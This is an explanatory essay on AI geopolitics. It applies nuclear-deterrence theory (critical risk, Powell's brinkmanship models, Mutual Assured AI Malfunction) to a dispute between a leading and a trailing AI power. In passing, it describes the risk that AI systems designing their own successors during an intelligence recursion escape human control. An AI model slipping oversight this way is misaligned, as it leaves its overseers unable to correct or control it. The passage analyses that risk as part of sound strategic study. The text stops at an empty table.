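# The Balance of Resolve Between the Leading and the Trailing AI Power

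## Why willingness matters when both AI rivals have nuclear weapons

In nuclear strategy, the balance of resolve is how much more willing one state is than another to run risks and accept losses rather than give in. Strategists apply the idea to disputes that neither state can safely settle by force. Many strategists hold that the state that cares more about the outcome makes more believable threats.

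Some writers on AI and international security describe a dispute in which one state comes close to building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work). A rival expects permanent subordination to follow, meaning a lasting loss of its independence or great-power status, so it threatens to sabotage the project while there is still time. The first state threatens to retaliate. Because both have nuclear weapons, neither can settle the dispute by superior strength alone, and a great deal depends on whose threat the other side believes.

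Here, "the leader" means the state ahead in advanced AI, and "the laggard" means the state behind it. In most of the literature, the leader is the United States and the laggard is China, or sometimes Russia.

### Who leads in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI, probably by about half a year, though estimates run from a couple of weeks to a year. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capability, has the longest record. On its index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, later put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind.

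The consensus ended in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

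Other tests of the same model point the other way. Kimi K3 scored only about 39 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, which surely matter more in a confrontation between states than building websites does. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind, and at least four. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to twelve months, according to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026).

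Some estimates give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. These percentages cannot be converted into months, because a difference of a few points on a test that the best models have nearly mastered can represent a long period of development.

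The gap may now be widening again. American companies have got better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Z.AI's next flagship model is late, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). So the size of the lead depends partly on the leader's own actions. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that because some Chinese capability comes from American models and chips, today's gap is a poor guide to what the gap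 would be if American companies slowed down.

Another reason for caution is that public comparisons cover only models that testers can access. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep its strongest system secret.

### The vocabulary of threats

Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from starting something, as when a shopkeeper puts up a sign saying that thieves will be prosecuted. Compellence uses a threat to make an opponent stop or undo something, as when a landlord tells a tenant to get rid of the dog or move out. Giving in to compellence is more visible, because the landlord can see the tenant comply, while a deterred thief can pretend he never planned to steal.

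Threats can also be divided into denial and punishment. Denial is a threat to make the opponent's project fail, and punishment is a threat to harm the opponent after it has acted. A bank relies on denial when it packs dye among its banknotes so that a robber ends up with worthless paper, while the prison sentence for robbery is punishment.

A threat's credibility is how likely the other side thinks the threatener is to carry it out. Parents who threaten to turn the car round on the way to the seaside have trouble making the threat credible, even if they mean it, because the children know their parents want the holiday too.

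A side's stakes are the difference between getting its way and giving in. Suppose a fisherman with one boat and a company with forty go to court over a single boat. The company will be richer than the fisherman whoever wins, but stakes don't depend on who ends up richer. The fisherman has more at stake because he would lose his living, while the company would lose a fortieth of its fleet.

Resolve is the willingness to run risks and suffer losses rather than give in. The British War Cabinet showed it in May 1940, when it chose to fight on rather than seek terms with Germany as France was collapsing. Large stakes can strengthen resolve, but they don't guarantee it. Denmark's independence had been at stake that April, and the Danish government gave in within hours. German troops were already in the country and Denmark had no real prospect of stopping them, whereas Britain had the Channel to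 protect it.

### From wrestling match to auction

Before 1945 a determined small state could inflict heavy losses on an invader, but determination seldom made up for a large difference in size. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND Corporation collection, the political scientist James Fearon explains that a state's ability to hold off an invader used to depend on its soldiers, tanks and aircraft relative to the enemy's, which in turn depended on its population, economy and allies. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed this only partly because they are so destructive. They also allow a state to destroy the enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. If the state also has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an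 attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, the enemy has no reliable defence and no reliable way of disarming it.

North Korea is his example. It has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either. A state like that would once have been basically helpless against a determined major power unless another major power stood behind it. Its small nuclear deterrent now makes it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. Nor have those warheads given Washington any noticeable ability to compel Kim Jong Un to stop developing his own.

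Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match and a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Size, strength and skill decide a wrestling match, so the stronger wrestler may win even if he cares less about winning. In a nuclear crisis, the two sides bid by taking risks. A side that is losing on the conventional battlefield can put its nuclear forces on alert, or even use a weapon or two, to raise the chance of a general nuclear war. The other side must then accept that higher risk or back down. The outcome depends on how much danger each government will tolerate for the sake of what is in dispute, so Fearon concludes that the balance of interests, meaning how much each side cares about the outcome relative to the other, matters at least as much as their relative conventional strength. He suggests that Kim plausibly cares more about keeping power than China, the United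 States or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule, and could therefore outbid all three in a crisis over that question.

Unlike an auction, in which only the winner pays, a nuclear crisis exposes both sides to risk, whichever eventually gives in, and it can end in catastrophe before either does. Fearon notes that nuclear war becomes more likely the more intensely the states care about what is at issue, and he lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples. A side that cares only a little can be expected to give in early when the other cares a great deal, but both may refuse to give in if they think their survival is in question.

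Fearon accepts that strength still matters, because better conventional forces might win marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent, depending on how much each side wants it. His account applies to a contest about AI only if nuclear deterrence outlasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. He argues that deterrence will outlast it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

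In the AI case, the first move would probably be sabotage. That expectation is the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

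Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state bidding for AI dominance endangers all states, including itself, if it loses control of its AI. If it keeps control and the AI is powerful enough, it can threaten its rivals' survival. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. Other writers call the second a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

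A six-month lead could be large enough to matter if AI systems begin to carry out AI research by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. They calculate that if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year. At that rate, a state that was six months ahead when the recursion began could gain five years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival got started. It is uncertain whether a recursion would go that fast, but the trailing state could not safely wait to find out.

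The sabotage they have in mind ranges from espionage and covert interference, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of the AI powers' current position, not as a treaty for governments to negotiate. They believe it already applies because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is not. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. A government that expects its rivals to disable its project before completion has little reason to begin. On this view, deterrence requires only that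 each side understands the situation.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states need to manage the standoff. In their view, states should make the order of escalation clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should also put large data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. They should agree on inspections that can distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre running ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually, and they hope the threat of sabotage will push states towards verification in the meantime.

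Most discussion of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) concerns whether sabotage would work. Much less of it addresses whether a government would order sabotage against a nuclear-armed state that had promised to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly assert that it would: "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." They do mention two precedents for preventive action. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both would have targeted the weaker power, whereas MAIM depends on the trailing state being ready to strike the leading one.

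The leader would also have ways to avert an attack on its AGI project. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, sorts them into three kinds. A state can harden and hide the project, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival, for instance by letting it observe the project or by sharing the technology. But an attacker may disguise covert sabotage as an accident or as someone else's work, and a threat to retaliate loses force when the victim cannot show whom to punish. The leader's threat to retaliate therefore needs as much scrutiny as the laggard's threat to strike.

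### Does having more to lose make a threat more believable?

Together, Fearon's auction and the MAIM proposal seem to imply that the leader should back off. If the balance of interests matters so much, and the laggard stands to lose its independence while the leader stands to lose only its lead, the laggard should be able to outbid the leader, and the leader should foresee this.

A state's resolve depends on both what it would lose by giving in and what it would lose in the disaster it is risking. Strategists combine the two in a measure called critical risk, the highest chance of disaster at which a side would still rather stand firm. A trailing state might dread subordination but dread nuclear war far more, in which case it would back down at fairly low odds of war, much as Denmark gave in to Germany in 1940 despite having everything to lose.

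Resolve adds to credibility only once the other side recognises it. Any government can claim that its survival is at stake, and one with modest stakes has an incentive to do so. The leader will therefore discount such claims. Mueller similarly argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

Credibility also depends on the particular threat. A shopkeeper with his life savings in his shop has far more to lose than a thief does, but nobody would believe his threat to burn the shop down to prevent a theft. The leader might similarly doubt that the laggard would carry out sabotage that would delay the leader's project by a few months and bring retaliation.

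The leader may also stand to lose more than its lead. If American officials believed that China would use any pause to overtake them, they would fear that giving way meant permanent subordination, which is what Chinese officials fear from letting the project finish. Both governments would then be trying to avoid the same loss, and a rule that favours the side with more to lose would favour neither.

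## How to compare the resolve of two opponents

The resolve of two governments is hard to compare because they want and fear different things. No common unit exists for weighing Chinese fears of subordination against American hopes for AI. In the 1950s, the RAND strategist Daniel Ellsberg got around this problem with the concept of critical risk, which compares each side's possible losses only with that same side's other possible losses.

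### Telling resolve apart from stakes and strength

People often confuse resolve with stakes, capability, tolerance of cost or reputation. A strike by bus drivers over pay helps show the differences. The union's stakes are the difference between the wage it wants and the wage on offer. Its capability is the harm it can do by keeping the buses off the road. Its tolerance of cost is how much lost pay its members can stand, which a large strike fund increases. Its reputation is what the employer expects of it based on earlier disputes. Its resolve is how long it would actually hold out before accepting the current offer.

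A union with a full strike fund will not spend it all on a trivial issue such as the colour of the canteen walls, so a union can have a high tolerance for losses and almost no resolve. A union that gave in last year may hold out this year because the company now wants to cut pensions, which would make its reputation out of date. And a union that can shut down a whole city may still settle early if its members fear that a long strike would bankrupt the company and leave them without jobs.

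In a nuclear crisis, capability matters mainly because it determines how bad a war would be for the other side, and a state can make war very bad with only a few warheads, as North Korea's small arsenal shows. Tolerance of hardship is also a weaker guide to resolve than it looks, because a government might put up with ten years of sanctions and still refuse to run a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war.

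Critical risk accounts for both a side's stakes and how much it fears the disaster it is risking. Stakes alone, the most tempting substitute for resolve, leave out that fear, as Denmark's surrender in 1940 showed.

### Critical risk

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the printed version of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg reduced a threat to two choices. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the victim's decision or punish it. Three outcomes matter to the victim: resisting without being punished, complying, and resisting and being punished. In a nuclear crisis these become prevailing, yielding and disaster. W, Y and D stand for how good or bad the side making the choice considers each outcome. Prevailing is best, disaster is worst, and yielding lies between them.

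Let r be the chance that standing firm ends in disaster. The side then prevails with a chance of 1 − r, so standing firm is worth, on average,

(1 − r)W + rD.

Yielding is worth Y for certain. The side will therefore stand firm as long as

(1 − r)W + rD > Y,

which rearranges to

r < (W − Y) / (W − D).

The fraction on the right is the critical risk. Its numerator, W − Y, is the side's stakes, and its denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If yielding is hardly worse than prevailing, the fraction is close to zero and the side will give in when there is even a small risk of disaster. If yielding is nearly as bad as disaster, the fraction is close to one and the side will accept almost any risk.

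In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Zagare and Slantchev trace the influence of Ellsberg's simple model on Schelling and later theorists of crisis bargaining. Two of these theorists, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, made critical risk part of their account of international crises in *Conflict among Nations* (1977). In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), Robert Powell arrives at the same fraction in different symbols and calls it resolve.

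Critical risk also connects resolve with credibility, because a threat should work when the target thinks the chance of punishment is higher than its own critical risk. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used these two numbers to explain why American threats worked against the Soviet Union over Cuba but failed against North Vietnam, a far weaker country. North Vietnam's leaders considered the struggle vital, so their critical risk was high. They also doubted that American voters would support a long war, so they thought the chance of punishment was low, and Washington could do very little to change either number.

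Ellsberg's lecture lists four ways a threatener can try to raise the victim's perceived risk of punishment: binding itself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit that it will lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure of what would be rational, and appearing irrational. None of these changes what the victim stands to lose by complying. To lower the victim's critical risk, the threatener has to make compliance less painful or the punishment worse.

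### Why the two sides need no common unit

The numbers that stand for W, Y and D have no natural zero and no natural size. An analyst could multiply all three of the leader's payoffs by ten, and the leader's stakes would look ten times as large. Its critical risk would stay the same, because the top and bottom of the fraction would grow together. Adding 50 to all three payoffs would make no difference either, because the 50s cancel. In symbols, if every payoff U becomes aU + b, where a is positive, then

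[(aW + b) − (aY + b)] / [(aW + b) − (aD + b)] = a(W − Y) / [a(W − D)] = (W − Y) / (W − D).

Temperature scales have the same property. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is a fifth of the way from the freezing point of water to its boiling point. The same room is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which is also a fifth of the way from 32 to 212.

An analyst can therefore score each side on its own scale and still compare the two critical risks. The comparison shows which government would accept the greater chance of disaster, which is what matters in a contest of risk-taking. It doesn't show whether subordination would hurt China more than losing its lead would hurt the United States. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, observes that most writers had used "resolve" vaguely. He thinks Powell's models justify defining it as a ratio of this kind, because the ratio helps determine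 who prevails.

The formula is somewhat circular. Since the scale is arbitrary, an analyst can always set W at 0 and D at −100. A Y of −60 then means only that the government would be indifferent between yielding and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. An analyst can use the formula to work out how resolve changes when one of the outcomes becomes better or worse, but not to derive a government's resolve from an independent measurement of its values.

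### A laggard and a leader

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each side values its present position at 0 and nuclear war at −100.

The laggard wants only to stop the leader's project, so prevailing leaves it at 0. Yielding means permanent subordination, which it rates at −60. Its critical risk is 60/100, or 60 per cent. The leader expects to gain 40 by completing the project and stays at 0 if it yields. Its critical risk is 40/140, or about 29 per cent. On these assumptions, the laggard is much more resolved than the leader. At a 45 per cent chance of war, for example, the laggard would stand firm and the leader would yield.

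Suppose the leader believes that if it stops, the laggard will overtake and subordinate it. The value the leader places on yielding then drops from 0 to −60, and its critical risk rises to 100/140, or about 71 per cent, which exceeds the laggard's. Alternatively, suppose the laggard's nuclear arsenal would still protect it after the leader built superintelligence. Yielding might then cost the laggard influence and wealth but not its independence. If it rates that loss at −15, its critical risk is only 15 per cent.

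| Side and assumption | W | Y | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard: yielding means subordination | 0 | −60 | −100 | 60% |
| Leader: yielding means forgoing a gain | 40 | 0 | −100 | about 29% |
| Leader: yielding means being overtaken | 40 | −60 | −100 | about 71% |
| Laggard: its arsenal still protects it | 0 | −15 | −100 | 15% |

The laggard has more resolve in only one of the four possible pairings, but this count is not evidence of the real odds, because different invented numbers would change it. The points at which the order changes are more informative. The leader matches a laggard at 60 per cent once it rates yielding at −44, so it can do so without fearing subordination quite as much as the laggard does. The laggard loses its advantage over a leader at 29 per cent once it rates yielding at about −29 or better.

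Resolve rises more when yielding becomes worse than when success becomes more valuable. To reach a critical risk of 60 per cent with yielding still at 0, the leader would have to value success at 150 instead of 40. For any payoffs in the formula, taking a point off the value of yielding raises critical risk by more than adding a point to the value of success. American officials who talk about the benefits of winning the AI race therefore give a weaker reason to expect resolve than officials who talk about the consequences of losing it.

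Fear of war can undo the effect of high stakes. If the laggard still rates subordination at −60 but rates nuclear war at −400, its critical risk falls from 60 to 15 per cent, the same level as if its arsenal protected it.

### What happens when neither side knows the other's resolve

Critical risk measures how much danger a side would accept to win. To predict how a crisis would end, an analyst also needs to know what each side expects the other to do. O'Neill points out that Ellsberg and Snyder, in their early work on deterrence, assumed probabilities for the opponent's moves. Game theorists instead derive them by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given the other's strategy.

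Powell built such models in the late 1980s from Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. Schelling compared two nuclear powers to climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. One can't plausibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, and the other has to worry that he will slip.

In the simplest version, from Powell's 2003 article, the danger rises as long as the crisis lasts, and each side decides how long to hold on. The side that quits first loses, and when it quits determines how much risk both have run. Like Fearon, Powell compares this to an auction, one in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays the second-highest bid.

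Suppose first that both sides know the laggard will accept a risk of up to 60 per cent and the leader only 29. The leader can't win, because the laggard will outlast it. Any risk the leader accepts before giving in gains it nothing, so it gives in at once and there is no crisis. The two sides don't need to know the exact figures, as long as both know which is higher.

This result is a reason to doubt that the AI dispute will produce a dramatic standoff that the more resolved side then wins. If the balance of resolve were obvious, the less resolved government would already have given way. The result also makes the theory hard to test against past crises, since the cases with the clearest balance of resolve should never have become crises.

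When each side knows its own resolve but can only guess at its opponent's, both may escalate in the hope that the other will quit. Holding on longer improves a side's chance of winning but adds to the chance of war, and each side stops when the extra danger is no longer worth it. That point can be far below its critical risk, which is the highest risk it would accept in return for certain victory. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because holding on longer would make victory only somewhat more likely.

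Powell finds that war is most likely when the balance of resolve is hardest to judge. If one side seems very likely to be less resolved, the crisis is short and fairly safe. The more evenly matched in resolve the two sides look, the more reason each has to hold out, and the greater the danger.

Beliefs affect the outcome as well as the danger. In Powell's model, a state backs down sooner if it thinks its opponent is tough, and later if its opponent thinks it is tough. A leader with a critical risk of 71 per cent could therefore back down before a laggard at 60 per cent, if the leader was convinced that the laggard would accept any risk and the laggard knew the leader believed this. O'Neill credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with a puzzle about this advantage of seeming tough: the weaker a side is, the more it needs to look resolute, so it is not clear why opponents don't take aggressive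 behaviour as a sign of weakness.

In an earlier paper, *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), Powell found that the side with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and that some states are more likely to escalate when their opponent is more resolved. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), Powell called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve. In the 1988 model, greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail, and clearing up misperceptions can make a crisis less stable.

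The game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, is much simpler than Powell's models but gives an idea of how extra resolve can backfire. Suppose the leader and the laggard choose at the same moment whether to stand firm or yield, and a side that yields gets Y whatever the other does. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side stands firm and the other yields, and critical risk doesn't determine which side does which. In the third, each side stands firm just often enough to leave its opponent indifferent between standing firm and yielding. A side is indifferent when the chance of disaster equals its critical risk, so each side stands firm with a probability equal to the other side's critical risk.

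With the original numbers, the leader stands firm 60 per cent of the time and the laggard 29 per cent. The leader gets its way in about 43 per cent of cases and the laggard in about 11 per cent. In about 17 per cent, both stand firm and disaster follows. The leader does far better despite being less resolved, because it takes a greater risk of disaster to make the more resolved laggard hesitate. Few people would forecast a real crisis this way, and an equilibrium in which one side simply gives in seems at least as plausible. Still, the example shows that a higher critical risk doesn't guarantee a better result once the opponent adjusts to it.

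Zagare and Slantchev note that a game with one simultaneous choice fits crises poorly, because crises consist of moves and countermoves. *"We haven't got but one more day"* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) has since modelled the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time.

Powell seems to have softened his view. His 2003 article describes brinkmanship as "fundamentally a contest of resolve", and in its model a more resolved state always holds on longer if both sides' beliefs stay the same. The perverse results therefore depend on how the modeller sets up the game, but beliefs matter in both the early and the later work. For the AI dispute, the safest approach is probably to treat higher critical risk as an advantage that an opponent's mistaken beliefs can cancel.

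### What the measure leaves out

Critical risk allows for only three outcomes, but a dispute over AI could end in many more. The leader might slow its project, admit inspectors or share some of the technology. The laggard might carry out a cyberattack that delays the project for a month and provokes nothing worse than sanctions. Powell also holds each side's payoffs constant during the crisis, but yielding may become much harder for a government once it has lost soldiers or made public promises.

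The formula also treats yielding as safe, which it may not be if the rival then builds an AI that nobody can control. Suppose yielding carries its own chance, q, of a disaster just as bad as war. If R is the original critical risk, the side will now stand firm up to a risk of

R + q(1 − R).

If the chance of disaster after yielding, q, is 20 per cent, the leader's tolerance for the risk of standing firm rises from about 29 to about 43 per cent. A side that faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it yields will always stand firm, however terrible the disaster, because standing firm adds no risk and leaves it better off if disaster doesn't happen.

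Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about the race to build AGI. If an uncontrolled AGI would ruin winner and loser alike, that harm cancels out of each side's decision, so fear of it does not slow the race. Tan assumes that the rival will keep racing regardless and that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan contrasts this with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. The argument fits nuclear war less well than uncontrolled AI, because a state can usually make war less likely by backing down.

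Military strength is also missing. In a later paper, Powell concedes that it plays virtually no role in standard accounts of brinkmanship, largely because theorists assume it away. He adds a trade-off in which using more force improves a state's position on the battlefield but raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* uses a similar model, in which conventional forces affect both the military balance and the nuclear risk. But it covers only disputes in which neither side's existence is at stake, and a laggard that expects permanent subordination might believe that its existence is.

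Another difficulty is that critical risk relies on expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the best average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to that theory: infinite value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. If a government regarded both subordination and nuclear war as infinitely bad, the top and bottom of the critical risk fraction would both be infinite, and the result would be undefined.

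Imprecise probabilities are the more practical worry, since nobody has good data on how often an attack on a data centre leads to war. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, observed that when the odds are this unclear, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. A leader with a critical risk of 29 per cent might therefore give in when its best estimate of the danger was only 20 per cent. But the consequences of letting a rival build superintelligence are just as unclear, so the same caution could make yielding look worse to the laggard and strengthen its resolve.

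Finally, governments are made up of people who may disagree. In his paper on Vietnam, Ellsberg complained that theorists presented crises as duels between the president and a personal enemy, leaving out public opinion and quarrels between officials, and so exaggerated how clearly governments can send or read signals. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), add that leaders still choose how to respond to an accident or an unauthorised attack, and that they differ greatly in their tolerance of risk and their ability to control anger and humiliation. They think this makes nuclear threats more credible, because no government can be sure that a frightened or humiliated opponent will stop when it would be rational to. If they are right, the balance of resolve could change as soon as a new president takes office, even if neither country has more or less to lose than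 before.

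## The case that the laggard's threat is more believable

The argument that the laggard is the more believable side has four premises:

1. If the leader completes its project, the laggard will fall into permanent subordination.
2. If the leader stops, it will lose only an advantage.
3. The side facing the larger loss will accept more risk.
4. The leader knows all this.

If the premises are true, the leader should expect the laggard to go through with sabotage even when the leader threatens to retaliate. The leader's threat looks weaker because a government that would lose only an advantage by stopping has little reason to endanger its cities.

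The premise about risk needs a small correction, because resolve depends on critical risk, not just on the size of the loss. The premise that the leader would lose only an advantage is more doubtful, because a leader that stops may itself fall behind.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* asks Americans to imagine that Beijing is about to build a self-improving superintelligence. Washington might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, so it should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to do the same if the United States is about to build one. This reasoning holds only if Chinese and Russian leaders take superintelligence as seriously as the Americans imagining the scenario.

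Most of the weight falls on the premise about subordination. Without it the laggard has no larger loss to point to.

### How bad subordination would have to be

"Subordination" can mean very different things. At worst, the regime falls. In China's case, the Communist Party would lose power and its leaders might lose their freedom or their lives.

A country could also keep its government and its borders but stop being a great power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe how this could happen to the United States. If it lost the AGI race but its nuclear deterrent survived, it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would therefore lose the power to police the globe.

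The mildest form is economic dependence. North Korea has nuclear weapons, but it relies on China for coal and food, which gives Beijing influence over it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, uses this example and warns that dependence can lead to something worse. If the American and Chinese economies grew explosively while Russia's did not, Russia would gradually lose every source of influence except its nuclear weapons, and the state might eventually collapse without being attacked.

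In the earlier example, the laggard was more resolved only if it rated yielding at about −29 or worse, on a scale where nuclear war is −100. The people who run the regime would surely rate its fall at least that bad. Economic dependence is probably not that bad, since many countries already depend on a stronger economy and put up with it.

The argument is harder to make when the loss is one of great-power status. Between 1989 and 1991, the Soviet Union lost its Eastern European allies and its position as a superpower, and then collapsed. It had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons throughout, but its leaders did not threaten to use them to stop any of this. The comparison is imperfect, because Soviet leaders had no single foreign project they could have destroyed to save themselves. Still, it suggests that a great power can decline a long way without its leaders gambling on nuclear war. The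 argument seems to require a loss that threatens the rulers' power and has a source they can attack.

A government needs less at stake to make a smaller threat believable. If a cyberattack carried a 2 per cent chance of war, a government with a critical risk of 3 per cent would be willing to launch it. Fear of economic dependence could therefore be enough to make a threat of hacking believable, but not a threat of missile strikes.

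The laggard needs only a higher critical risk than the leader's, which is much easier to believe of a government whose members want to survive than a critical risk of 100 per cent. Some writers go much further. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a contest in which states regard the loss of sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction. Critical risk would then reach 100 per cent, and no threat of retaliation could hold the laggard back.

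### Why a rival might treat the project as an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the fullest defence of the subordination premise in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could quickly develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons that gave it overwhelming advantages in battle. In their view, the pace of invention matters more than any particular weapon, because such a state would field each new breakthrough sooner than its rivals. They call many ordinary military disadvantages "costly but bearable", but think this one would not be bearable.

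They don't think promises would help. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They therefore expect powerful states to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence".

Hendrycks and Khoja also describe a danger that doesn't depend on the leader's intentions. During an intelligence recursion, AI systems would design their successors with little human oversight. The leader might lose control of the resulting systems, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

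This fear makes the laggard's threat more believable. Suppose both governments think that a completed project has a 20 per cent chance of escaping control, with results as bad as nuclear war. Letting the project finish is then more dangerous for the laggard, and its critical risk rises from 60 to 68 per cent. The leader's expected gain from finishing drops from 40 to 12, and its critical risk falls from about 29 to about 11 per cent. This second fall depends on the leader believing that nobody else will build the same thing if it stops. If it expects the laggard to do so at the same risk, its critical risk returns to about 29 per cent.

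Three RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe a bid for dominance through superintelligence, which they say can count as an act of war, and that a state threatening sabotage in response is defending itself. This argument matters for credibility because a government that sees itself as acting in self-defence will find it easier to justify an attack to its officials, its public and other countries. The argument doesn't increase what the laggard stands to lose.

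The claim has a legal weakness. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. A state acts pre-emptively when it strikes just before its enemy does, and preventively when it fights now because it expects to be worse off fighting later. An attack on a data centre that is training a model looks preventive, whatever the model could eventually do.

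Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but governments came to accept nuclear deterrence after seeing what atomic bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nothing has yet demonstrated the power of superintelligence in this way, and by the time something did, the laggard might have lost its chance to act.

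In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as Washington did over Cuba, rather than let the other gain a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, meaning that it was rapidly improving itself.

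Low-level sabotage needs much less justification. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it, as part of their job. A government could begin hacking an AI project without deciding that it faced an act of war.

### What Delaney's 25 per cent covers

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney restates the MAIM argument as three claims about China and the United States and estimates how likely each is to be true.

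| Claim | Assuming that | Credence |
|---|---|---|
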